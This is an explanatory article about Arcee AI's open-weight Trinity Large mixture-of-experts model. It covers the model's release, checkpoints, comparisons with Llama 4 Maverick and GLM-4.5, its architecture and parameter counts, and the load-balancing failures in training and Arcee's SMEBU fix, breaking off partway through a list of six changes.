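# Arcee AI's Trinity Large: a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model

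## What Arcee released in January 2026

Trinity Large is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 employees, released it on 27 January 2026. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, lists that date. *Arcee AI launches 400B-parameter sovereign US language model* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarises an interview from the same day with Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer. The model has about 400 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it writes. Anyone may download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it.

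Arcee announced the model in a release post, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, and described it at greater length in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The company said that it had trained a 400-billion-parameter model from scratch, that it was giving the model away under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use, and that the model performed about as well as two established rivals, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The parameter count is rounded from the figure of about 398 billion in Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the model card (the page that accompanies the download). In December 2025 Arcee was still announcing 420 billion.

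### How developers make such a model

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Arcee pre-trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which will continue any text but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the training text.

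Post-training teaches the base model to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of requests and good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and the training program rewards the better ones. Sirovatka and colleagues used automatic checks where possible, such as whether a reply followed a required format, and a second model's scores for other tasks. These steps usually produce an instruct model, which replies directly. A reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps first, sometimes running to tens of thousands of tokens. This helps with mathematics and planning but makes each answer slower and more expensive.

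Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. About 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, and the computation per token depends more on that number than on the total.

An "open-weight" model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", though the stricter use of that term requires more. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), used it for models that also come with their training code and data. Few large models would meet that standard. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Press reports often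 call Trinity Large "open source", but "open-weight" is the safer term.

### Three checkpoints from one run

Arcee published three checkpoints from the same training run, named TrueBase, Base and Preview. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.

TrueBase is the earliest checkpoint. Arcee saved it after 10 trillion tokens, before adding any examples of instructions and replies and before annealing, in which developers usually finish a run by gradually lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Such a checkpoint is unusual. Atkins told Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter and podcast, that since about the time of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model family, developers have put more and more post-training material into late pre-training because the model then responds better to reinforcement learning. The base models they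 publish therefore already behave somewhat like assistants. Few checkpoints of this size let researchers study what a model learns from text without examples of instructions and replies.

The technology news site VentureBeat went further and wrote that TrueBase would let companies in regulated industries perform "authentic audits", which seems too strong because an auditor who holds the parameters still cannot see the training text. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists research and specialised fine-tuning as the intended uses and does not mention audits. Arcee also warns there that it has not trained the checkpoint for safety or helpfulness, and that fine-tuning it takes substantial computing power and expertise. TrueBase also lacks the later training on long documents, so its context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, is only 8,192.

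Base is the model after training on all 17 trillion tokens, with annealing, and Arcee calls it its best pre-training checkpoint. Comparing Base with TrueBase shows how much the last part of the run changed the model, but not which change in training was responsible, because between the two checkpoints Arcee added seven trillion tokens, changed the data mixture and lowered the learning rate.

Preview, an instruct model, is the one meant for conversation. Sirovatka and colleagues call it a preliminary release, made quickly because they had spent most of their time on the computing cluster on pre-training. Sources differ on how much post-training it received. Arcee AI's model card lists 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning, while Atkins told Interconnects that the post-training set was 230 billion tokens. The larger figure may belong to the reasoning version, which was still in training,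 but Atkins did not separate the two. Arcee recommended Preview for creative writing, role-play and voice assistants, and told users to expect "rough edges" in coding agents, programs that let a model write and run code over many steps. It offered Preview free on OpenRouter until at least the end of February.

The reasoning version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, followed in April 2026, and The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* covers that release. In January, Atkins told Interconnects that the model was scoring in the mid-eighties on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, but that figure came from the unfinished reasoning checkpoint. Preview, the version people could download that day, scored about 24.

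### The two rivals

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Like Trinity Large, it is a mixture of experts. It is also almost exactly the same size, with 400 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, according to Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025). Meta's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, placed it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. According to VentureBeat, the model had a mixed reception, and Yann LeCun, a former Meta researcher, later admitted that the company had used several specialised versions of it to inflate its test scores. In *Llama 4 landed with a thud*, Atkins called the models powerful but the release rushed.

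The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, developed GLM-4.5 with Tsinghua University and released it in July 2025. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 23 trillion tokens. The model can reason at length or answer immediately. In the GLM-4.5 Team's own tests in late July 2025, it ranked third overall among the models compared.

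Arcee's two claims of parity concern different checkpoints. Arcee compares Preview with the instruct version of Maverick and calls them "roughly in line". Preview is ahead on two of the four tests in the release post and behind on the other two. By January 2026 Maverick was nearly ten months old and had few admirers, so matching it was a modest achievement for a model that Arcee places at the frontier in the same post.

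The comparison with GLM-4.5 is between base models. Sirovatka and colleagues call Trinity Large Base's scores "competitive" with those of GLM-4.5 Base and note that their model uses about two and a half times fewer active parameters. In the release post, Arcee AI made the stronger claim that Base matches and exceeds other open base models. Neither claim covers Z.ai's post-training of GLM-4.5, including the reasoning that made it a strong product, and Preview had no counterpart to that. Atkins gave Interconnects a fair reason for choosing this target. GLM-4.5 Base was new when Arcee set its goals in July 2025, knowing the work would take six months, and Z.ai's later GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 added post-training to the same base.

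### What "from scratch" covers

Arcee trained the model from scratch, starting with random parameters instead of another company's finished model, and worked with two partners. Prime Intellect, a start-up that began in 2024 with a marketplace for computing power, hosted the 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips used for training and helped to build the training software. DatologyAI, a data-curation company co-founded by the former Meta and DeepMind researcher Ari Morcos, assembled the text. The first page of the technical report names 23 people. Seven of them, including the first two, work for Prime Intellect, and DatologyAI is listed as a team. Atkins told Interconnects that thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day.

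For the post-training data, Sirovatka and colleagues used prompts by human writers and instructions generated by "stronger teacher models". Training on text from other models is common practice and does not make the claim false, since no other model's parameters went into Trinity Large, but it means that systems Arcee did not build partly shaped the model's behaviour as an assistant.

### From customising models to training them

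Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, founded the company in 2023 after working at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. At first Arcee did only post-training, adapting open models to the tasks and data of large organisations. Most of these were Meta's Llama models or models from the French company Mistral. Sixty-four Nvidia H100 chips were enough for that work.

Arcee AI released the weights of AFM-4.5B, the first model of its own, on 29 July 2025. *Announcing the Official Launch of AFM-4.5B* (Atkins, 2025) describes a small model for ordinary business hardware, trained on data from DatologyAI. The company later called it a "can we do this at all" experiment in *The Trinity Manifesto*. It began planning a very large model immediately, but first released two smaller mixture-of-experts models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, in December 2025.

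| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-4.5B | July 2025 | 4.5 billion | all | 8 trillion |
| Trinity Nano | December 2025 | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion |
| Trinity Mini | December 2025 | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | about 398 billion | about 13 billion | 17 trillion |

Mini was the main preparation for Large. Arcee had learned from AFM-4.5B that a plan can look complete on paper and still fail in practice, and Atkins told Interconnects that the company chose Mini's size to make Large less risky. In its manifesto, Arcee describes both Mini and Nano as "training wheels" that turned out well enough to release, but Atkins said the company made Nano because it had spare computing time and wanted to try a small model with many layers. Arcee called Nano charming and warned that it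 might be unstable.

Arcee rehearsed for Large by training Nano for about 30 days and Mini for about 45, on 512 chips. It then moved both models to its old 64-chip cluster for fine-tuning and ran into trouble there, so for Large it built fine-tuning into the pre-training software and kept everything on one cluster. The first attempts at Large still broke down, after early stages that looked much like those of Mini and Nano.

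### Why a small company took this on

Arcee has given three main reasons, most often that American customers would not use Chinese models. McQuade told Interconnects that large US companies were uncomfortable with them even as the best open models were increasingly Chinese. Arcee itself had built on Alibaba's Qwen for some projects and then stopped. Before Trinity, Arcee wrote in *Deep Dive*, its announcement of the AFM-4.5B preview, that models from the leading Chinese laboratories "rarely satisfied Western compliance standards". In the manifesto, it added that compliance officers ask where a base model came from, what data went into it and which licences govern it.

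This is Arcee's own account of a market it sells to, and it names no customers. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, that many companies had turned to Chinese open-weight models over the previous year because they were much cheaper. The reluctance to use Chinese models is probably real in fields such as finance and defence, but its extent is unknown.

Arcee had built much of its business on Meta's Llama models. McQuade described Meta as the main American supplier of open models until it "kind of got out of it". VentureBeat exaggerated when it wrote that only OpenAI, with its gpt-oss models of summer 2025, and Arcee were still making new open models from scratch in the United States. Lambert was himself working on OLMo, the research institute AI2's open model family. Still, he had counted at least ten large open mixture-of-experts models from Chinese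 developers in 2025, and saw fewer people building open models in the United States.

The third reason, dependence, would have applied even if Meta had stayed. A company that customises other people's models can do nothing if those developers stop releasing them. Atkins said that if Arcee failed, he wanted the cause to be its own execution and not that "some company just stopped releasing good open models". Arcee AI also reports that on some demanding tasks, further post-training brought smaller and smaller gains, and the remaining errors pointed to abilities that the base model lacked.

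Arcee still had no guarantee of buyers. Atkins told Interconnects that he had never wanted the model's nationality to be its main selling point, because people will eventually use whichever model is best. McQuade described the demand as largely a matter of "if you build it, they will come". By then Arcee had set aside most of its paying customer work to free its researchers, and had spent about $20 million on the attempt.

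## How the model is built

Trinity Large is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers, and passes the vector through 60 layers in turn. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, which contains the experts, processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

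Sirovatka and colleagues give the equations and dimensions. Arcee AI has published the code that runs the model, which settles some points the equations leave unclear. The reasoning version has the same architecture as Preview, according to its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*.

### Attention

In the sentence "The committee postponed the vote because it lacked a quorum", a model that is to continue sensibly after "it" has to connect that word with "committee". Attention makes such connections. For every token, the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function known as softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the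 output is the weighted average of the values. For the token at position t, looking back over positions s:

weight(t, s) = softmax over s of ( q(t) · k(s) / √128 )

output(t) = sum over s of weight(t, s) × v(s)

Each query, key and value has 128 entries, and dividing by √128 stops the dot products from growing with that length. The layer does this in 48 parallel "heads", each with its own query matrix, so that different heads can pick up different relations between words. Together the heads produce 6,144 numbers, which a final matrix reduces to 3,072.

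Trinity Large departs from this standard scheme in several ways, one of which saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all past tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key/value cache, grows with the length of the text. Trinity Large has 48 query heads but only 8 key/value heads, so six query heads share each set of keys and values, and the cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each query head had its own set.

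To keep training stable, the attention layer normalises every query and key. It divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Leaving those factors aside, a normalised vector of 128 entries has length √128, so the dot product of a query and a key cannot exceed 128. The attention score is that dot product divided by √128, so it cannot exceed about 11.3. Sirovatka and colleagues wanted such a limit because they trained with Muon, an optimiser (the rule for changing the parameters at each step) under which attention scores tend to grow. *GLM-4.5* describes the same normalisation in Z.ai's model.

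The last change is a gate on the output. From the token's own vector x, the layer computes a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 6,144 outputs and multiplies the two:

gated output = output × σ(W x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A gate value near zero shuts that output off for that token. The idea comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and has better experimental support than most parts of the design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters and a conventional one with 1.7 billion. On the larger model, this gate raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95, so the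 larger size alone does not explain the gain.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the gate nearly eliminated loss spikes, the sudden jumps in prediction error that can ruin a training run. At one high learning rate, the model failed to train without the gate but trained normally with it. The gate also changed where attention goes. Because the weights in an attention head must add up to 1, they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and they often go to the first token. In their tests, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Arcee could afford only one long run, so the stability was probably worth more to the company than the two points on MMLU.

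### Local and global layers

The 60 layers repeat in groups of four, three local and one global, for a total of 45 local layers and 15 global ones. A local layer compares each token only with the most recent 4,096 tokens, including itself, while a global layer compares it with all tokens so far. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a comparison of ten new designs, Raschka (2026) notes that Google's Gemma 3 and Xiaomi's models have five local layers for each global one, and that Arcee's ratio and window size resemble those of AI2's Olmo 3.

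The two kinds of layer also handle word order differently. The dot product between a query and a key does not depend on where the tokens are, so attention needs added information about position. Trinity's local layers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the dot product only through the difference between their angles, so the score reflects the distance between the tokens. The global layers add no position information. They still have some information about order because each token can draw only on earlier ones, which, as Raschka explains, gives the computation a direction. The vectors that reach a global layer have also already passed through local layers that encode position.

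The arrangement follows *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that models with rotary positions in every layer had trouble with very long texts, and that its mixture of local and global layers did better than full attention on both long and short ones. Trinity's local layers never handle a distance greater than 4,095 tokens, however long the document is. Its global layers don't use rotary positions, so they have no rotation angles to extend for longer texts.

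Later experiments mostly support the choice. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters. Models with three windowed layers to each position-free global layer predicted text better than models with full rotary attention, and handled texts longer than any in training better. But after further training on long texts, they performed worse than hybrids with linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The windows were 128 tokens wide, and widening them reduced the problem. Trinity's windows are 32 times as wide, so the weakness may hardly affect it, though nobody has run that comparison at its size.

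The saving in memory is easy to work out. For each token, a layer stores one key and one value for each of 8 heads, or 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number that is 4,096 bytes. For a text of 131,072 tokens:

- 15 global layers × 131,072 tokens × 4,096 bytes = 8.05 GB
- 45 local layers × 4,096 tokens × 4,096 bytes = 0.75 GB

The cache takes about 8.8 GB in total, provided the software discards what the local layers no longer need. If all 60 layers were global, it would take 32.2 GB, or 193 GB without sharing keys and values. GLM-4.5 has 92 layers and the same number and size of key/value heads as Trinity Large, according to the table of dimensions in *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on a later model. GLM-4.5 has no local layers, so it needs about 49 GB for the same text. Local layers save no memory on texts shorter than 4,096 tokens. The smaller cache matters most to anyone serving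 many users at once, since each conversation needs its own cache.

### The experts and the router

In a conventional, "dense" layer, a single feed-forward network processes every token. Only the first six of Trinity Large's 60 layers are dense; Arcee had planned three before its early training runs failed. Each of the other 54 layers has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks four for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

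An expert is a small network of three matrices, each 3,072 by 3,072. Two of them each turn the incoming vector into a new list of numbers. The network passes one list through a smooth function that suppresses negative values, multiplies the result by the other list entry by entry, and applies the third matrix to the product. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so any specialisation develops during training.

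The router holds a learned vector eᵢ for each routed expert. When a token's vector u arrives, the router gives every expert a score between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = σ(u · eᵢ)

It then selects the four experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ. The bias bᵢ is a correction that a separate rule raises when an expert has been getting too few tokens and lowers when it has been getting too many. Arcee devised a new version of that rule for Trinity Large. Finally, the router divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the four and uses the result as a weight:

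gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the four selected scores)

result = shared(u) + 2.448 × (sum over the four of gᵢ × expertᵢ(u))

The bias therefore affects which experts are selected, but not how heavily their outputs are weighted. Suppose expert A scores 0.70 with a bias of −0.05, and expert B scores 0.66 with a bias of +0.02. With the biases added, B ranks above A, 0.68 to 0.65, and may take the last available slot. Once B is selected, its weight is based on its original score of 0.66. If the bias also entered the weights, every correction for an uneven workload would distort the output.

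The equations in the technical report omit the factor of 2.448, but the report lists it among the model's settings, and the code applies it. It gives the four routed experts together about two and a half times the weight of the shared one. Trinity Large scores each expert independently, which Sirovatka and colleagues say keeps the router's numbers more stable. Many older designs use softmax instead, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall.

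The general design comes from *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, DeepSeek made two main changes to earlier designs. It split large experts into many small ones, so the router can combine them more finely for the same amount of computation. It also added a shared expert for knowledge that every token needs, so the routed experts don't all have to learn it. The survey notes that the shared expert is optional, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B doesn't have one.

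Arcee partly reversed the first of these changes. Trinity Mini picks 8 of 128 experts, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in each layer, while Trinity Large picks 4 of 256, which allows about 175 million. Trinity Large's experts are also larger. Each is as wide inside as the vector it receives, while each of DeepSeek-V3's is less than a third as wide as its input. Sirovatka and colleagues made this choice to increase throughput, the number of tokens the hardware can process per second. They do not argue that it improves the model, and by DeepSeek's reasoning it should make the model slightly worse.

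Normalisation surrounds both parts of every layer. The layer normalises the vector before the attention or feed-forward step and normalises the step's result before adding it back:

new x = x + Norm₂( step( Norm₁(x) ) )

At the start of training, the learned factors in Norm₂ equal 1/√60, or about 0.13. Each of the model's 120 steps therefore changes the vector only slightly. If the changes are uncorrelated, they add up to a root mean square of about 1.4, compared with about 11 if the factors were 1. Training can later increase any layer's contribution. Raschka notes that the placement of the norms resembles Gemma 3's, but the scaling by depth is different.

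### Counting the parameters

Anyone can check Arcee's headline figures from the published dimensions. One expert has 3 × 3,072 × 3,072 parameters, or 28.3 million. In each attention layer, the query, gate and output matrices are 3,072 by 6,144 and the key and value matrices are 3,072 by 1,024, for a total of 62.9 million parameters. The vocabulary has 200,192 entries, according to the configuration file in Arcee AI's *Trinity-Tokenizer*. The model has separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the end, which is the default for this architecture in Hugging Face's *AFMoE* documentation.

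| Component | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 54 layers × 256 × 28.3 million | 391.38 | 6.12 |
| Shared experts | 54 × 28.3 million | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Attention | 60 × 62.9 million | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Dense networks | 6 × 3 × 3,072 × 12,288 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Routers | 54 × 256 × 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Input and output matrices | 2 × 200,192 × 3,072 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
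| Sum | | 398.63 | 13.37 |

Both sums match the model card's figures of about 398 billion and 13 billion. The active count includes the whole input matrix, although the model looks up only one row of it for each token. Leaving out the other rows lowers the count to 12.8 billion, which still rounds to 13 billion.

The same arithmetic explains the 420 billion parameters that Arcee announced in December 2025. Replacing a layer of 257 experts with a dense network removes about 7.2 billion parameters. Arcee did this to three layers, which removed 21.5 billion in total. Adding these back to the sum gives 420.1 billion.

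It also helps where the sources are ambiguous. The model card lists "256 (1 shared)" experts with four active, which Lockwood, in published notes on the model, took to mean one shared expert and three routed ones. That would make only 11.8 billion parameters active. Arcee's code also contradicts this reading, because the router picks four experts and the layer adds the shared one, so five process each token. The technical report's text mistakenly sets the size of a head to the model's width divided by the number of heads, which would be 64. The report's table gives 128, as does the code, and heads of 64 would reduce the active count to 11.5 billion.

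Trinity Large needs enough memory to hold all 400 billion parameters, not just the 13 billion it uses for each token, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. The weights alone take up about 800 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 400 GB at 8 bits.

### How sparse it is

In its release post, Arcee AI calls the model unusually sparse, as measured by the routing fraction, the share of routed experts that each token uses. Ranking the models by the share of all parameters that are active gives a different order.

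| Model | Routed experts used | Routing fraction | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.78% | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Trinity Large | 4 of 256 | 1.56% | 398 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.13% | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 8 of 160 | 5.0% | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% |

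Maverick has half of Trinity's routing fraction but a larger active share. The reason is that some parameters work on every token whatever the router does:

active parameters = always-used parameters + routing fraction × routed parameters

Maverick alternates dense layers with expert layers, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), and each expert layer also has a shared expert. Even if all 400 billion parameters belonged to routed experts, the 1/128 active for each token would be only 3.1 billion. Maverick must therefore use at least 13.9 billion of its 17 billion active parameters for every token. For DeepSeek-V3, *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 187 million attention parameters in each layer. The model has 61 layers, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so attention accounts for 11.4 billion of its 37 billion active parameters.

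Trinity Large always uses 7.3 billion of its parameters, more than half of the active total. So using two routed experts instead of four would halve the routing fraction but cut the active parameters by only 23%. Active share is the better measure of the cost of running a model, and by that measure Trinity Large is the sparsest of the four. In late 2026 it was still sparser than the newer models in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash activates 13 of 284 billion parameters, or 4.6%, and GLM-5.2 activates 40 of 753 billion, or 5.3%.

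Sirovatka and colleagues write that Trinity Large has four times the sparsity of GLM-4.5, but the two models differ by a factor of 3.2 in the fraction of routed experts used per token and by 2.7 in the share of parameters that are active. They are right that Trinity Large has about two and a half times fewer active parameters.

Sparser routing explains only part of that difference. Based on the dimensions in *GLM-5*, the routed experts that GLM-4.5 uses for each token have 16.8 billion parameters, compared with 6.1 billion in Trinity Large. Its attention layers have 12.5 billion, compared with 3.8 billion, so GLM-4.5 uses nearly as many parameters for attention as Trinity Large uses in total for each token. Nearly half of the difference comes from Trinity Large having fewer layers, half as many attention heads and a narrower vector. *GLM-4.5* reports that Z.ai chose to make its model deeper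 and less wide than its rivals, because deeper models reasoned better, and to give it two and a half times the usual number of attention heads.

### Borrowed parts

Almost everything in the design has a published precedent, and Sirovatka and colleagues credit the earlier papers. They also took the sigmoid scores and the selection bias from a 2024 paper on load balancing by Wang and colleagues, and the double normalisation from several earlier models. The new load-balancing rule is their one real invention in the architecture. Reusing published methods is sensible for a small company building its first very large model, since other developers had already found many of the faults. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a later, much smaller dense model with the same combination of attention parts: three local layers to each global one, rotary positions only in the local layers, and gated attention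 throughout.

The equations, dimensions and code show what the model computes, how large it is and how much memory it needs, and anyone can check these against the downloaded files. The documents offer little evidence on whether each design choice made the model better. Qiu and colleagues tested the gate on a model about one twenty-fifth the size, with texts of 4,096 tokens. The benefit may well carry over to Trinity Large, but Arcee did not test this by training a large model without the gate.

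The gap is widest for sparsity, which Arcee's efficiency argument depends on most. Lockwood notes that Arcee's account includes no test of how sparsity trades off against performance. Such a test would compare models trained on the same data, some using four experts per token and others eight or sixteen. Without one, readers cannot rule out that a less sparse Trinity would have scored noticeably higher for a moderate increase in cost. Using eight routed experts would have raised the active parameters from 13.4 to 19.5 billion, still well below GLM-4.5's 32 billion. But it would have slowed training, and Arcee had paid for little more than 30 days on the cluster.

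## Why the first training runs failed and what Arcee changed

Arcee's first few attempts to train Trinity Large all failed in the same way. Atkins told Interconnects that the first ten days went badly. A run would begin well, but after about a trillion tokens the experts would "start to go crazy". A trillion tokens is about 10,000 training steps at the batch size Arcee began with.

Sirovatka and colleagues report that the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, at first fell as expected, and the experts received roughly equal shares of the tokens. Then the router began sending more and more tokens to some experts and few or none to others. The loss stopped falling, and scores on test tasks levelled off too.

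*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) explains why uneven routing tends to get worse. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training becomes better suited to similar tokens and so attracts more of them, while the others get little training and fall behind. Atkins attributed part of the trouble to the model's unusual sparsity.

Arcee tracked the problem with a measure called MaxVio, short for maximal violation:

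MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − mean load) / mean load

An expert's load is the number of tokens it receives in one training step. MaxVio is 0 when all loads are equal and 1 when the busiest expert has twice the mean load. Its maximum in Trinity Large is 63, which would occur if one expert were among the four chosen for every token. In the failed runs, MaxVio held steady for a while and then rose suddenly.

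Hou and Yurtsever note that MaxVio tracks only the busiest expert, so a layer can look balanced while some experts receive very few tokens. Li, Jin and colleagues describe a failure that MaxVio cannot detect, in which every expert gets its fair share of tokens but the experts never learn to do different things. A low MaxVio therefore rules out the collapse Arcee saw, but it does not show that all 256 experts are useful.

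Arcee first tried three small repairs. It lowered the learning rate. It stopped applying weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters towards zero, to the factors in the normalisation steps. It raised the small constant that keeps those steps from dividing by a number close to zero. Each repair helped for a time, but then MaxVio climbed again.

### The standard balancing rule

Older mixture-of-experts models kept the loads even by adding a penalty for imbalance to the loss. The drawback is that the router is then trained for two aims at once, predicting text and spreading the work. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved the correction from the loss to the selection bias that the router adds to each expert's score. DeepSeek-V3 made the method popular, and Arcee used it for Nano and Mini.

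After each training step, the rule compares every expert's load nᵢ with the mean load n̄ and moves its bias by a fixed amount γ:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + γ × sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

The sign is +1 for an expert with too few tokens and −1 for one with too many. Wang and colleagues chose a γ of 0.001. At 0.0001 the biases adapted too slowly, and at 0.01 they fluctuated late in training and worsened the balance.

Arcee objects that a bias moving in fixed steps can "never fully settle". Suppose an expert would receive an even share of the load at a bias of 0.0104. With steps of 0.001 from zero, the bias can reach 0.010 or 0.011 but nothing in between, so it keeps jumping back and forth across the right value. Sirovatka and colleagues add that the problem grows with the number of experts. If all the biases in a layer move by γ, the combined size of the change is γ times the square root of the number of experts, or 16γ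 for Trinity Large's 256 and 11.3γ for Mini's 128. They suspected that this jitter was one cause of the instability.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the jitter is large enough to wreck a training run. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) studies an idealised case in which the router's scores stay fixed and γ is small enough. According to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026), that paper proves that the rule then brings every expert's load to within E − 1 tokens of its fair share, where E is the number of experts. For Trinity Large, that is within 255 tokens of a fair share of about 1.6 million per step, which is negligible. Real scores change during training, so the proof does not settle whether the jitter could wreck a run.

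DeepSeek-V3 also has 256 routed experts per layer, and DeepSeek trained it successfully with the standard rule, so a fixed step with 256 experts does not by itself make a run fail. The comparison is not exact, because DeepSeek-V3's routing is less sparse and DeepSeek used a different optimiser.

### Arcee's replacement

Arcee named its own rule Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates, or SMEBU. It makes large corrections when an expert is far from the mean load and small ones when it is close. With Arcee's settings, each training step ends with these calculations for every layer:

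1. Relative shortfall: vᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄
2. Clamped step: dᵢ = 0.0005 × tanh(2vᵢ)
3. Centring: cᵢ = dᵢ − (mean of all the d in the layer)
4. Momentum: mᵢ ← 0.5 × mᵢ + 0.5 × cᵢ
5. New bias: bᵢ ← bᵢ + mᵢ

The first line divides by the mean load, which makes the result independent of the batch size. The tanh function in the second line is nearly linear close to zero and levels off at +1 and −1, so the raw step shrinks smoothly as an expert approaches balance and never exceeds 0.0005. The table compares this step with the standard rule's step at the usual γ of 0.001.

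| Expert's load | Relative shortfall | Raw SMEBU step | Standard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens | +1 | +4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | +10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% below the mean | +0.05 | +0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | +10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% above the mean | −0.05 | −0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | −10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Twice the mean | −1 | −4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | −10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every token | −63 | −5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | −10 × 10⁻⁴ |

The standard rule changes an expert's routing bias by the same amount whether its load is 5% below the mean or double the mean. SMEBU changes the bias almost ten times as much for the overloaded expert. But because of the clamp, an expert with twice the mean load gets nearly the same update as one that receives every token.

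Centring removes any shift that all the biases share. This shift doesn't affect routing, because adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged, but it could build up over a long training run.

Momentum spreads each correction over several steps. Half of it takes effect immediately, a quarter at the next step, an eighth at the one after, and so on. If an expert's raw steps alternate between +d and −d, the bias ends up moving by only a third of d each time. Arcee used momentum to reduce the noise that comes from each batch containing different text. The benefit is probably modest, because the whole correction still arrives within a few steps. Hou and Yurtsever also argue that a bias that sums past errors already averages out such noise, because the positive and negative errors cancel.

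In a preliminary test, Arcee also tried a version without the clamp, in which the step grows in direct proportion to the error. Sirovatka and colleagues report that it lowered MaxVio quickly early in training but caused instability later. They give no figures.

The table also shows that SMEBU's largest raw step is half the usual fixed step, and its steps are far smaller near balance. If Arcee's failed runs used the common value of γ, reducing γ might have helped too. Sirovatka and colleagues do not give the value those runs used or mention trying a smaller one.

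### Six changes at once

With little time left on the cluster, Arcee stopped trying one repair at a time and made six changes together:

1. It replaced the standard balancing rule with SMEBU, which it had tested only briefly and at very small scale.
2. It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the model's large matrix multiplications. Eight-bit numbers are faster to process, but they are less precise.
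3. It added z-loss, a penalty that keeps the scores behind the model's next-token probabilities from growing without limit.
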